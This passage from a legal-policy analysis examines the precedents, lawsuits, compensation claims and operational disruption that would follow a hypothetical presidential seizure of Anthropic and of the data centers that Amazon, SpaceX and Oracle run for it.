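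A narrower order would avoid much of this difficulty. The president could let Amazon keep its buildings and machines but order it to continue serving Anthropic on the existing terms, including payment. Amazon would lose its right to suspend or cancel the service, but its other customers might notice no change. The order would not require anyone to write rules for the industry.

The president could also put a time limit on the order. Frankfurter declined to say how he would have judged a seizure that was "only for a short, explicitly temporary period" and ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A 30-day order to Amazon on those terms would fit the situation he left open. It would also interfere with Amazon far less than the steel seizure interfered with the mills.

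Even with a 30-day order, the president would be commanding a private company without a statute that authorizes it. He also has the least need to rely on his constitutional powers for this kind of order, because the Defense Production Act may already allow something similar. If the act applies, he can use it and be in Jackson's first category, where his power is strongest. The act might not apply if he wanted Claude to keep serving ordinary businesses, which is hard to describe as a defense need, and he would then be going beyond what Congress gave him. If Congress let the act expire on December 11, he could at least say that he had no milder procedure to use, though the companies would reply that Congress chose to let it expire.

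The best modern precedent for burdening bystanders is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the Iranian hostage crisis, President Carter agreed to move American companies' claims against Iran out of American courts, and President Reagan suspended their lawsuits. The companies had nothing to do with the hostage-taking. The Supreme Court found no statute that specifically authorized the suspension, but upheld it unanimously. It held that when Congress has not granted a particular power, that does not always mean it disapproves of the president using it.

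That helps a president who is accused of ignoring Congress's will, but the case had features that a cloud order would lack. Presidents had settled Americans' claims against foreign governments for well over a century, and Congress had passed laws that accepted the practice. The companies could also take their claims to a new international tribunal. Presidents have no similar record of ordering one company to keep supplying another that the government has seized.

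### Bystanders' property in earlier emergencies

Military officers have long taken property from people who had no dispute with the government. During the Mexican War, a trader named Harmony followed the American army into enemy territory with his goods. When he decided to go no further, Colonel Mitchell detained him and seized his wagons, mules and merchandise. Harmony sued, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Mitchell. In the Civil War, the army used three steamers owned by a man named Russell to carry military freight. The Court accepted that the government can take property this way, but only in an extreme emergency that leaves no time for "a resort to any other source of supply".

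These cases suggest that being a bystander does not protect an owner if the danger is immediate enough, and that a court would look at each supplier separately. Several companies rent out Nvidia chips, so the government might replace SpaceX's machines by buying capacity elsewhere. Replacing Amazon's Trainium chips in Indiana would be much harder, because software written for them does not run on other hardware. On this test, the president would have a better claim to Amazon's site than to SpaceX's, but for either he would still have to show an emergency comparable to a military emergency in the field.

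President Lincoln's seizures are the closest precedent for taking bystanders' property without a statute. Early in the Civil War he took over railroads in an area where fighting had already interrupted the movement of troops to Washington. Frankfurter declined to treat this as a general power because the seizure took place amid actual hostilities and Congress ratified it.

Frankfurter's concurrence included tables of seizure statutes and past seizures. He sorted the seizures by date and legal authority, and did not consider whether the owner was a party to the dispute. President Wilson seized industrial facilities 11 times during the First World War, each time acting, or claiming to act, under an act of Congress. President Roosevelt did so 12 times before June 1943. Three of those seizures were authorized by statute, and six came after Congress had declared war. The other three, all between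 June and December 1941, were made in circumstances comparable to Truman's.

The three plants were defense plants with labor troubles, owned by North American Aviation in California and by Federal Shipbuilding and Air Associates in New Jersey. Time reported that 2,100 soldiers took possession of the Air Associates factory because Roosevelt thought the company's president had defied federal mediators. In each case the government took the plant where the dispute was, not the property of a separate supplier, so the three seizures don't support an order against Amazon. Frankfurter thought three isolated cases could not establish even the narrower power that Truman claimed.

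As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended the North American seizure, but in 1952 he refused to treat it as a precedent. One difference he saw was that North American had direct contracts to supply the government with defense goods. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022, and the government's lawyers would certainly mention it. But that contract covers computing for the Pentagon, so it has little bearing on the machines those companies rent to Anthropic.

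### The railroads and the telephone lines

The First World War provides better examples of a government reaching everything it needed. By late 1917, wartime traffic had overwhelmed the railroads, and freight could not be loaded or moved. In a proclamation dated December 26, Wilson (1917) took possession of the country's railroads from noon on December 28, along with terminals, sleeping cars, private car lines, grain elevators, warehouses and telegraph lines. The proclamation therefore covered companies that were not railroads, such as the Pullman Company, which owned sleeping cars, and meatpackers, which owned private car lines.

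Wilson defined this property by its use, taking anything "commonly used upon or operated as a part of" a rail system, whoever owned it. A similar order today could cover all the chips, buildings and network equipment commonly used to run a developer's models. It would include Crusoe's buildings and Oracle's machines at Abilene without listing their owners, which would help because the ownership is hard to trace.

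But Wilson had a statute, a 1916 act that let the president, in wartime, take control of "any system or systems of transportation, or any part thereof". He mentioned his other powers in a general phrase, but he did not need to depend on them. He also limited the seizure by leaving out street railways, though he said he might take them later by a further proclamation. Congress then supervised the takeover. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*, a 1918 act guaranteed that the railroads would return to private control within 21 months of a peace treaty. They did so in 1920.

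In the summer of 1918, Western Union refused to accept a wartime labor board's decision, and its telegraph operators threatened to strike. On July 16, Congress passed a joint resolution that let President Woodrow Wilson take over telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems for the rest of the war. Six days later he took control of every telegraph and telephone system in the country, including telephone companies that had no part in the dispute. The postmaster general ran them, mostly through their existing managers.

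Both seizures support the government's practical argument. Wilson's officials could not have run the railroads properly without the terminals and cars that other companies owned. But in both cases Congress gave the government the power to reach those companies. The telephone seizure also weakens any claim that there is no time to ask Congress, which acted within weeks of the threatened strike. A president today could fairly reply that Congress has been unable to finish even its annual defense bill, though a national emergency might speed it up.

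### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was a mail-order and department store company with about 30 million customers. During the Second World War its management repeatedly refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, and in December 1944 Roosevelt ordered the army to take over its properties in several cities. Unlike Amazon, which would be a bystander, Ward was a party to the dispute. The case is relevant because the government justified seizing a retailer largely by what might happen at other companies. In a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join the strike if he did nothing.

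Roosevelt relied mainly on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which covered any facility equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of materials useful to the war. Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war effort, as Lawfare recounts. Judge Sullivan (1945), in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, agreed that the act did not apply. He checked several dictionaries and found none that defined production to include retail sales.

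Sullivan then asked whether Roosevelt could act without the statute, and again ruled for the company. He accepted that a president might seize a particular railroad in a war emergency if the armed forces needed it to move troops, but he thought a president could not take all the country's railroads without Congress. By the same reasoning, a president might have some claim to one data center that the armed forces urgently needed, but very little claim to every data center that serves Anthropic.

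The government won on appeal, by two votes to one. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*, Judge Evans (1945) used a broad definition of production from an earlier labor law, one that included handling and transporting goods. He also held against Ward its 35,466 applications for priority supplies, in which the company had told the government that it needed them for the war effort. He even suggested that children who collected waste paper were engaged in war production. A data center would easily qualify under a definition that broad.

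But Evans was interpreting a statute during a world war, and he expressly declined to decide whether Roosevelt could have acted on his own. In November 1945, after the government had returned the properties, the Supreme Court set the ruling aside as moot, which left no binding decision on either question.

Montgomery Ward also shows how a president is likely to write such an order. One of Roosevelt's orders against the company, also in The American Presidency Project, cited both a 1940 military draft law and his position as commander in chief. A president who seized Anthropic and its suppliers would probably cite every statute with a plausible connection to computing and fall back on the Constitution only if the courts rejected them all.

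| Seizure | Did it take property from owners outside the dispute or danger? | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads near Washington, Civil War | Yes | The president's own power, ratified by Congress |
| Railroads, 1917 | Yes, including sleeping cars and private car lines | Act of 1916 |
| Telegraph and telephone systems, 1918 | Yes, every system in the country | Joint resolution of July 1918 |
| Three defense plants, 1941 | No | The president's own power, before the US entered the war |
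| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | No, but it was mainly a retailer | Act of 1943, which the courts disagreed about |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Mostly no | The president's own power, rejected by the Supreme Court |

Apart from Lincoln, these presidents had Congress's permission when they extended their actions to companies outside the dispute. A court would not treat six examples as a rule of law, but the government could not claim a long practice of taking suppliers' property without a statute.

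### Who could sue

An order that covered more companies would also give more companies a reason to go to court. To sue, each would have to show that the order had caused it concrete harm that a court could remedy. Amazon could easily show this if federal officials took over its data center or stopped it from canceling a contract.

At Abilene, the joint venture that owns the buildings could also sue if officials occupied them or interfered with Oracle's lease. The lenders would have a harder time because they would need to show that the seizure had reduced the value of their collateral or caused a missed payment. A worry about future repayment might not be enough. Customers who lost their machines to make room for Anthropic could sue over that loss. Amazon's shareholders usually could not sue, because the injury would be to the company.

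A supplier might sue even if it were willing to obey the president's order. The Defense Production Act protects companies from contract claims when they follow an order issued under it, but an order based only on the Constitution would not. Ordinary contract law often excuses a company that obeys a government order in good faith. Still, a company with billions of dollars at stake would want a court to confirm that it was excused before it broke a contract.

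The steel companies kept their cases separate, and the largest had different lawyers. John W. Davis, who argued for the companies, told the U.S. Supreme Court that individual litigants had brought seven such cases against Sawyer. Separate cases let each company use its own facts. In an affidavit reproduced by Lone Dissent, an archive of Supreme Court records, one plaintiff swore that the government had never placed an order with it under the 1948 draft law. Amazon could produce similar evidence that it had received no rated order and would have accepted one. That would help Amazon show that the government had ignored a milder option, but it would not help a supplier that had refused such an order.

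All seven steel cases were in Washington, because companies then generally had to sue a cabinet secretary there over official acts. Congress changed that in 1962. A company can now sue where the seized property is or where much of the dispute took place, and sometimes in its home district. Amazon could sue in Indiana, Oracle in Texas and SpaceX in Tennessee, and each case would go to a different federal appeals court. The government might also sue first, as it did against Montgomery Ward on the day the army took possession. Ward had already sued the War Labor Board in Washington, and Judge Goldsborough had considered that case, *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board*, in June 1944.

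A win for one company would not automatically protect the others. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs full relief. If a judge in Texas blocked the seizure of Oracle's machines, the president's order could still apply to Amazon unless Amazon had also won in court. Companies can try to sue as a class, but differences in their contracts could make that difficult.

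Courts could also reach different results because the order required different things of each company. One judge might let a 30-day order to Amazon stand because Amazon kept its property and Anthropic kept paying the bills, while another might stop federal officials from occupying SpaceX's Colossus 1. The government could then run Claude on Amazon's chips but not on SpaceX's, and might have to abandon any training run that needed both Anthropic's staff and SpaceX's hardware.

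The type of harm would also matter, because a judge will not usually issue an injunction if money would fairly compensate the company later. In 1952 the government argued that money would be enough for the steel companies, but the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that they could recover it for an unlawful seizure and thought the damage to their businesses would be hard to measure. Amazon would face similar problems if officials were inside its data centers. A lender that had not received a few interest payments would have a much weaker case for an injunction, because its loss is a sum of money.

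A ruling for the suppliers could also damage the president's case against Anthropic. He would have justified the seizure as a way to prevent a disaster, and Anthropic's lawyers could now argue that the seizure couldn't prevent one because the government no longer had the suppliers' computers. But if he had left the suppliers out of the seizure, Anthropic's lawyers could have made the same argument on the first day.

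Even a successful lawsuit might come too late. A district judge blocked the steel seizure on April 30, 1952, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day, and the government held the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case on June 2. Sullivan suspended his own ruling in favor of Montgomery Ward while the government appealed, and the army stayed until after the war. A president with a weak legal claim could therefore control Anthropic for weeks or months, more than enough time to copy its weights.

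## Who would have to be paid?

If a president took control of Anthropic or a supplier's data center for even a few weeks, the government would owe money. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, so a company whose buildings and machines it occupied would have a strong claim. But some of the companies with the largest losses might not own any of the property taken. Anthropic could lose the use of rented machines, or SpaceX could lose a customer, and American courts have often refused to award compensation for lost contracts.

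### Paying for temporary possession

The leading cases come from the Second World War, when the army often took a building for a year or two and then returned it. General Motors had a twenty-year lease on a Chicago warehouse where it stored car parts. In June 1942 the government condemned about 93,000 square feet of it for a year. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the rent for empty floor space. General Motors had offered to prove that moving out cost more than $46,000 and that it lost over $31,000 in fixtures. It also still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

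In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Fifth Amendment as covering "every sort of interest the citizen may possess", so tenants can claim compensation as well as owners. When the government temporarily takes a building from a long-term tenant, it owes the price such a tenant would charge someone to use the building for a short time, taking moving costs into account. It must also pay for fixtures it destroys, but not for lost profits or goodwill.

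Tenants sometimes get little or nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946) that a tenant that loses the whole remainder of its lease gets the value of the space for that time minus the rent it would have paid. A tenant already paying market rent therefore gets nothing, and a tenant whose lease ends automatically on condemnation also gets nothing. In *United States v. Westinghouse* (1950), the Court also denied a tenant moving costs because the government had occupied the space until the lease ran out.

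When the government takes over a working business, it may owe more than rent. From November 1942 to March 1946, the army ran the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for its own personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the brothers who owned the company stayed on as manager. The laundry had no other plant, so it stopped serving its regular customers. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage beyond ordinary wear.

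In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the laundry could also claim compensation for the loss of its customers, because the government had in effect stopped it from doing business. But the laundry could recover only what a buyer would have paid to have those customers temporarily, and it had to prove that a buyer would have paid anything. The dissenters objected that the army had never used the customers.

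In May 1943, the US government seized coal mines to avert a strike, which raised the question of who bears the losses while a business is under federal control. The government posted signs reading "United States Property!" at the mines. At one of them, it appointed the company's president as operating manager, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950). That mine lost $36,128.96 in a little over five months of federal control. The Court of Claims awarded the company $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase that a federal board had recommended.

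The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951, but the justices disagreed about the reason. Four thought a government running a business should keep the profits and bear the losses, like any other proprietor. Justice Stanley Reed, whose fifth vote decided the case, would have charged the government only for losses it had caused. The other four would have awarded nothing, partly because the company had not shown that its mine had any rental value.

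That disagreement could matter a great deal to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that is probably accounting charges, since the loss is about nine times the compute bill. But a court would have to decide which losses the government had to cover. Under Reed's approach, Anthropic could recover the income it lost when customers left because of the takeover, but not losses it would have had without the takeover.

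The government may owe nothing if it stops a business from operating but doesn't take possession of it. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines to free equipment and workers for the war. The government never occupied the mines, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the U.S. Supreme Court denied the owners compensation. An order to halt a training run would closely resemble the gold mine order if SpaceX kept its machines and could use them for other work. SpaceX could argue that the restriction was severe enough to amount to a taking, but companies rarely win that argument. A court would weigh the economic harm, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

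### Losing only a contract

In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at well below the market price. Omnia's lawyers said the contract covered 18,000 tons, almost a third of Allegheny's expected 1918 output, and that Omnia had already resold all of it. Before Allegheny delivered any steel, the government requisitioned the mill's entire 1918 output. It told Allegheny not to fill Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the plant if Allegheny tried. Omnia's lawyers put its loss at $990,000.

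In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had not taken it. Justice George Sutherland reasoned that if Allegheny had refused to deliver, the government would have enforced a statute, not Omnia's contract. If the government had refused to pay, Allegheny could have claimed just compensation, not the price Omnia had agreed to pay. The government had therefore acquired none of Omnia's rights. It had only made the contract impossible to perform, which lawyers call frustration. For such losses, the Court held, "the law affords no remedy".

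Sutherland was also thinking about cost. The government had taken over railroads, shipyards, telephone lines and the output of many factories during the war. If Omnia had won, the government would have had to pay for an "appalling number" of broken contracts. A court would have the same worry today if the government took over a data center with thousands of customers.

Eight years later, the Court ruled for a company whose position looked similar to Omnia's. The Niagara Falls Power Company could divert 10,000 cubic feet of water a second through its canal, and International Paper had the right to draw 730 of those cubic feet for its mill. At the end of 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the power company could produce with the canal's water. He let it sell the power to companies on a list, which did not include International Paper. His representative wrote that the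 order was "intended to cut off the water" going to the paper company. The mill had no water from February to November 1918, at a cost of $304,685.36.

In *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), the government argued that it had taken electricity, not water. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument as a quibble, though three justices disagreed with the result. New York law treated the right to the water as real estate, so International Paper owned its part of the canal's water power as fully as the power company owned the rest. Omnia, by contrast, had only Allegheny's promise to sell it steel.

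A company that has only a contract for something can still be owed compensation if the government takes over the contract. Brooks-Scanlon had contracted to buy a new ship for $831,630 and had paid about half of that when the government requisitioned the unfinished hull in August 1917. The government told the shipbuilder to finish the ship under the existing contract and promised to pay the remaining installments. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the company's place under the contract and so had taken the contract itself. It owed what a willing buyer would probably have paid for Brooks-Scanlon's rights on the date of the requisition. Prices had risen sharply since the contract was made, so those rights could be worth much more than the installments already paid.

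The statute in that case also let the president cancel private contracts. In *De Laval Steam Turbine Co. v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court treated such a cancellation as a taking, but excluded the company's expected profits from the compensation.

Courts still follow *Omnia*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved airport security screening from the airlines to a new federal agency. This ended the business of Huntleigh, a private company with contracts with about 75 airlines. Congress had allowed the agency to take over such contracts if it paid for them, but the agency did the screening itself. In *Huntleigh USA v US* (2008), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large claims for money against the government, held that Huntleigh was owed nothing. The trial court had noted that either side could end the contracts, generally on 30 to 90 days' notice.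 It had also rejected a claim for goodwill based on *Kimball Laundry*, because the government had not taken Huntleigh's business.

General Motors and Chrysler dropped many of their dealers during their bankruptcies in 2009. In *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), dealers claimed that the government had demanded this in return for rescuing the manufacturers. The Federal Circuit refused to dismiss their loss as mere frustration of contract, because they alleged that the government had targeted their contracts. But it required them to show that the contracts would have had value without the rescue. Other dealers in a related case failed to prove this and lost their appeal in 2019.

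### What kind of right a compute contract gives

A developer that lost rented machines would therefore want to show that it had a property right in them, like the one International Paper had in the water. Anthropic's contracts probably differ on this point.

| What the developer has | Closest case | Its likely position if the government takes the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lease of a whole building, such as Anthropic's twenty-year lease in Kentucky | General Motors | It can claim as a tenant |
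| Lease of particular chips, such as those Anthropic will get through Broadcom | International Paper | It can probably claim, because a lease of equipment is a property right |
| Reserved chips that the provider runs in its own building | Between International Paper and Omnia | It depends on the contract and state law |
| A right to an amount of computing, on whatever machines the provider chooses | Omnia | It probably gets nothing |

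The hardest cases involve reserved chips. A developer's claim to compensation is stronger if the contract identifies specific machines and prevents the provider from replacing them. It is also stronger if the developer controls how the machines are used, as OpenAI does under CoreWeave's bare-metal agreement. The provider would reply that the developer never has physical possession, because the provider's technicians run the building and can cut off access. Accountants decide whether a contract contains a lease by asking whether the customer controls identified equipment. A developer that reports its compute contracts as leases could cite that as evidence, but a court would not have to accept it.

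International Paper won even though it could not have identified any particular water in the canal as its own. Anthropic could argue that a reserved share of a data center is just as much property as a share of a canal. But New York had long treated water rights as real estate, and no state has a comparable rule for computing capacity. Many contracts also give the customer a service and no interest in the provider's equipment, and a court would probably enforce such a clause as written.

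Anthropic's contract with SpaceX could count as a lease at one site but not at the other. Anthropic has the use of all of Colossus 1, so its rights there resemble a lease, especially if SpaceX cannot move Anthropic elsewhere. It has only part of Colossus 2, so its claim there would depend more on whether the contract names particular halls or machines.

### If the government took SpaceX's machines

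Suppose the government takes over the machines that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and keeps them for six months. At full delivery, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month, so the rent for those six months would be about $18.6 billion.

SpaceX would have the best claim, because the government would have taken possession of its property. It would be owed the market rent for six months, and the $18.6 billion in the contract would be strong evidence of what that rent is. The government would argue that Anthropic's price probably includes electricity, maintenance and technicians, some of which the government might pay for itself. It could also argue that Anthropic had agreed to a high price because it was desperate for compute. SpaceX would have to prove that other customers would have paid as much.

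If the government wanted SpaceX's staff to keep running the site, it might need legal authority to take a service as well as a building. In the General Motors case, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open whether the government could condemn services such as heat and light.

Anthropic would claim that the government had taken its right to use the machines. Its compensation would be the market rent minus the contract price, so the claim has value only if rents have risen. Suppose similar machines now rent for $4 billion a month, or $24 billion over six months. The government would pay about the same total whether Anthropic has a lease or only a right to a service, but the split would differ. With a lease, SpaceX should end up with the contract price of $18.6 billion and Anthropic with $5.4 billion. With only a right to a service, Anthropic would get nothing and SpaceX could claim the whole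 $24 billion.

Giving all of the compensation to SpaceX follows from what the U.S. Supreme Court said about Allegheny, though it sounds unfair. Allegheny was entitled to just compensation, not the price in Omnia's contract, so a seller that had promised a low price could receive more when the government requisitioned its goods than it would have under the contract.

Anthropic would have a stronger claim if it could show that officials seized the machines to cut off Claude. A letter like the one about International Paper's water would be very useful, and the car dealers' case gives some support to the argument that the government targeted the contract. If officials instead ordered SpaceX to keep performing Anthropic's contract, but for the government, Anthropic could rely on Brooks-Scanlon's case and claim the contract's value. The government's lawyers could easily avoid that by requisitioning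 the machines and leaving the contract alone.

From early 2027, SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would have a firm right to only about three months of service, worth $9.3 billion at the contract price. The government would argue that no buyer would pay much for six months of rights that SpaceX could cancel on three months' notice.

Anthropic's largest loss might be the business it could no longer do, and it would have trouble recovering that loss from anyone. The General Motors decision excludes lost profits. The Kimball Laundry decision allows payment for lost customers only when the government has effectively closed the business, and Anthropic could still serve many of its customers from Amazon's and Google's machines. If Anthropic has a lease, the cost of moving its work might increase the award, but not if the government keeps the property until the lease ends. Anthropic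 would probably have no claim against SpaceX, because contract law usually excuses a supplier whose property the government has seized, even without the Defense Production Act's protection.

### If the government took Anthropic and stopped paying SpaceX

If the government took over Anthropic, left SpaceX's property alone, and told Anthropic's managers to stop paying, $18.6 billion of payments would fall due over six months.

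SpaceX would have a weak takings claim. Like Huntleigh, it would have lost business because the government acted against its customer. It would still have its machines, and could use them for its own models or rent them to someone else.

SpaceX's better claim would be against Anthropic for breach of contract. It could demand the unpaid fees, minus whatever it earned by renting the machines to others after it stopped serving Anthropic. If SpaceX cut off service after a month without payment and found a new customer a month later at the same price, it would lose about $6.2 billion. Half of that would be for computing Anthropic had already used, and half for the month the machines stood idle.

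Anthropic would argue in its defense that a government order prevented it from paying. SpaceX could answer that it should not have to supply $3.1 billion of computing for nothing. Even if SpaceX won, it might have trouble collecting while federal managers controlled Anthropic's bank accounts.

SpaceX would have a much stronger claim if the government forced it to keep serving Anthropic without payment. The government would then be using SpaceX's machines, and SpaceX could seek their rental value as compensation for a taking. At the contract price, that would be the full $18.6 billion.

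SpaceX could also sue the government for breach if the government formally took over Anthropic's contract and then stopped paying. The government might rely on *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), in which a buyer of government silk lost the chance to resell it at a profit because a federal railroad embargo delayed the shipment. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government, when sued over a contract, is not liable for the effects of its "public and general acts as a sovereign". This defense would probably fail, because a decision to stop paying one supplier is hardly public and general.

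Anthropic would also have a claim, for the temporary taking of the whole company. In theory, the government would owe what an operator would have paid to run Anthropic for six months, plus compensation for damage done in that time. No one rents frontier developers, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence. The government would point to Anthropic's losses and argue, as the dissenters in the Pewee case did, that the company had no rental value to lose. Anthropic could reply that the U.S. Supreme Court thought a business might have valuable customers even while losing money, and that its own revenue was $16.3 billion in half a year. The loss of customers when SpaceX cut off service would also strengthen Anthropic's claim, because the government would have caused that loss by refusing to pay.

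The government might return the company but keep a copy of the weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property that the government can take. Model weights would almost certainly qualify, but their value is harder to settle. Anthropic would say that it had lost control of its most important asset, while the government would say that Anthropic still had the weights and could still sell Claude. Courts generally look at what the owner lost, not what the government gained. Anthropic might therefore get little for a secret military copy, but much more if the government gave the weights to a competitor.

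### Lenders and chip lessors

Besides the borrower's promise to repay, lenders often have a security interest, which lets them seize and sell property such as chips or buildings if the borrower defaults. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers of materials had liens on unfinished navy boats. When the government took ownership of the boats, the suppliers could no longer enforce the liens, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them.

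A lender would have a good claim if the government permanently took the chips that secured its loan. Its compensation would be the value of its interest, which cannot exceed the unpaid debt or the chips' value. A six-month seizure would cause less obvious harm, because the lender would still have its collateral when the government left. But AI chips lose value quickly, and the lender might show that the borrower had missed payments while the chips aged. The government would reply that the borrower's compensation covers the loss of use, and that the lender should seek repayment from the borrower. Lenders would often try to get a share of that compensation through their loan agreements.

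A financing company will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If the government took the chips, the financing company could claim their market rent, and Anthropic could claim any amount by which that rent exceeded what it owed under the lease. If the government took Anthropic and kept using the chips without paying, the financing company would have much the same claim as SpaceX would for being forced to provide service. But if the government let the financing company take the chips back, the company would mainly have lost a customer and would probably have to find another.

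Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of chip-leasing debt. If a takeover led to missed payments and lenders called on that guarantee, Broadcom would lose a great deal even though the government had taken none of its property. Its claim against the government would be one of the weakest, because its loss would come from its own promise to repay someone else's debt.

All of these companies would also have to wait to be paid. International Paper lost its water in 1918 and won its case in 1931. Kimball Laundry lost its plant in 1942, and in 1949 the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence. Courts can add interest, but a new company that had borrowed heavily to buy chips might default long before it got a judgment.

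### If the seizure was unauthorized

When courts decide takings claims, they usually assume that officials had authority to act. If the president lacked that authority, the government could argue that the seizure was an official's wrongful act, for which the public owes nothing. The Supreme Court mentioned this risk in the steel case and cited *Hooe v. United States* (1910), which refused payment when officials had used property without Congress's permission. So a company could win an order returning its data center and still have trouble getting paid for the weeks the government held it.

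The government tried a version of this argument against International Paper, saying late in the case that Congress had not authorized the Secretary of War to take the water. Justice Holmes gave this "scant consideration". He wrote that the government had needed the power in wartime, had used it, and had raised no doubts about its authority until it was time to pay. But the U.S. Supreme Court also found that the National Defense Act of 1916 covered the order, so it did not have to decide what happens when no statute applies.

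The Pewee case also helps owners. Roosevelt seized the coal mines on May 1, 1943, almost two months before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, and the company still received $2,241.26. But the opinions did not rest on any finding about his authority, so the case is encouraging evidence for owners but does not establish a rule.

More recent Federal Circuit decisions distinguish between officials who make a legal mistake while doing their jobs and officials who act with no authority at all. The government can still owe compensation in the first case. If the president seized Amazon's machines under a plausible but mistaken reading of the Defense Production Act, Amazon would have a reasonable chance of being paid. If he relied only on the Constitution and lost in court, its chance would be worse.

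Amazon would tell one court that the president had no power to seize its machines, and might later have to persuade another that he had enough power to make the government pay for them. The government would have to reverse its arguments too, and after International Paper's case a judge might have little patience with that. Amazon could reduce the risk by asking for an injunction early, before it had much compensation to claim.

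If the courts refused to award compensation, the companies could ask Congress to ratify the seizure or pass a law compensating them. Suing the officials personally would probably fail. The trader Harmony won such a suit against Colonel Mitchell in the nineteenth century, but in 1988 Congress turned most of these cases into claims against the United States, which is broadly exempt from liability for officials' discretionary decisions.

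## What would a takeover of shared data centers disrupt?

A takeover could also hurt people and organizations that own nothing in a data center and have no claim to compensation, such as a hospital that keeps patient records on machines in the same building. The number affected depends mostly on the site, since some data centers run only one AI developer's work and others hold the systems of thousands of unrelated customers. Lenders could also lose money, because several cloud providers have borrowed heavily against what developers have promised to pay them.

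### Which sites the government could separate

Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana and SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis would be among the easiest sites to take over, because both run Anthropic's work. Officials could occupy either one without touching another company's systems, and Claude could keep running there if the technicians stayed. If officials gave the machines to someone else, Anthropic and its customers, including businesses that have built Claude into their own software, would lose capacity immediately. A bank's fraud checks might slow down even if its records are in another state.

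Oracle's Abilene campus probably belongs in the same group. According to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, there.

Colossus 2 is harder to separate because Anthropic rents only part of it. Even if Anthropic's chips are in their own halls, they probably share a power supply, cooling and outside network links with SpaceX's other machines. Officials who held only Anthropic's part would depend on SpaceX for all three. If they took the whole site, they would also control machines that run SpaceXAI's models. It would be simpler to leave SpaceX in possession of the site and have it give the government accounts on a particular block of machines.

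A general cloud region is the hardest case. A region is a group of data centers that a provider sells as one location, such as Amazon's in Northern Virginia. Customers mostly rent virtual machines, which are shares of physical computers, and Amazon's software decides which computer runs each one. One building may therefore hold data from banks, hospitals and government agencies without physical barriers between them.

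The AI chips in a region are easier to separate from other customers' services than the buildings are. Most business software runs on general-purpose processors, so Amazon could reassign its AI chips without interrupting a bank's database. The reassignment would instead disrupt other customers that use AI.

| Kind of site | Example | If officials took possession | If the provider reassigned the AI chips |
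|---|---|---|---|
| Campus serving one developer | Project Rainier, Colossus 1 | The direct effects would fall on one developer and its customers | The developer would lose capacity immediately |
| Reserved part of a larger site | Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 | Officials would need the owner for power, cooling and network links | Other users of the site might notice nothing |
| General cloud region | Amazon's Northern Virginia region | Officials would hold the systems of thousands of unrelated customers | Other AI customers would lose capacity, but ordinary business systems could keep running |

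### The Amazon outage of October 2025

No government has seized a cloud region, but Amazon's Northern Virginia region partly failed on October 19 and 20, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains the failure.

The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. One Amazon program writes plans for these addresses, and three copies of another apply them. That night, one copy fell far behind. A second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its outdated one, which the second copy deleted. This left DynamoDB's address blank, and the software could not repair it.

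Engineers restored DynamoDB's address in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers depends on DynamoDB to check in with each server every few minutes. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed checking that the system could not clear the backlog. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. New machines then waited hours for their network settings, and a service that spreads traffic between machines began removing healthy ones.

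For much of that night and morning, customers could not start new virtual machines. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones or silence. Some customers could not sign in to manage their systems, and some data-analysis systems stayed down until the early hours of October 21. The failure also took the messaging app Signal offline for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

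Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout. An AI model on those machines could have kept answering requests if it did not need one of the failed services, although its operator might have been unable to add machines when demand rose. This is mildly encouraging for a government that wants to take over a site without changing anything, because the hardware doesn't need constant instructions from the cloud's management systems.

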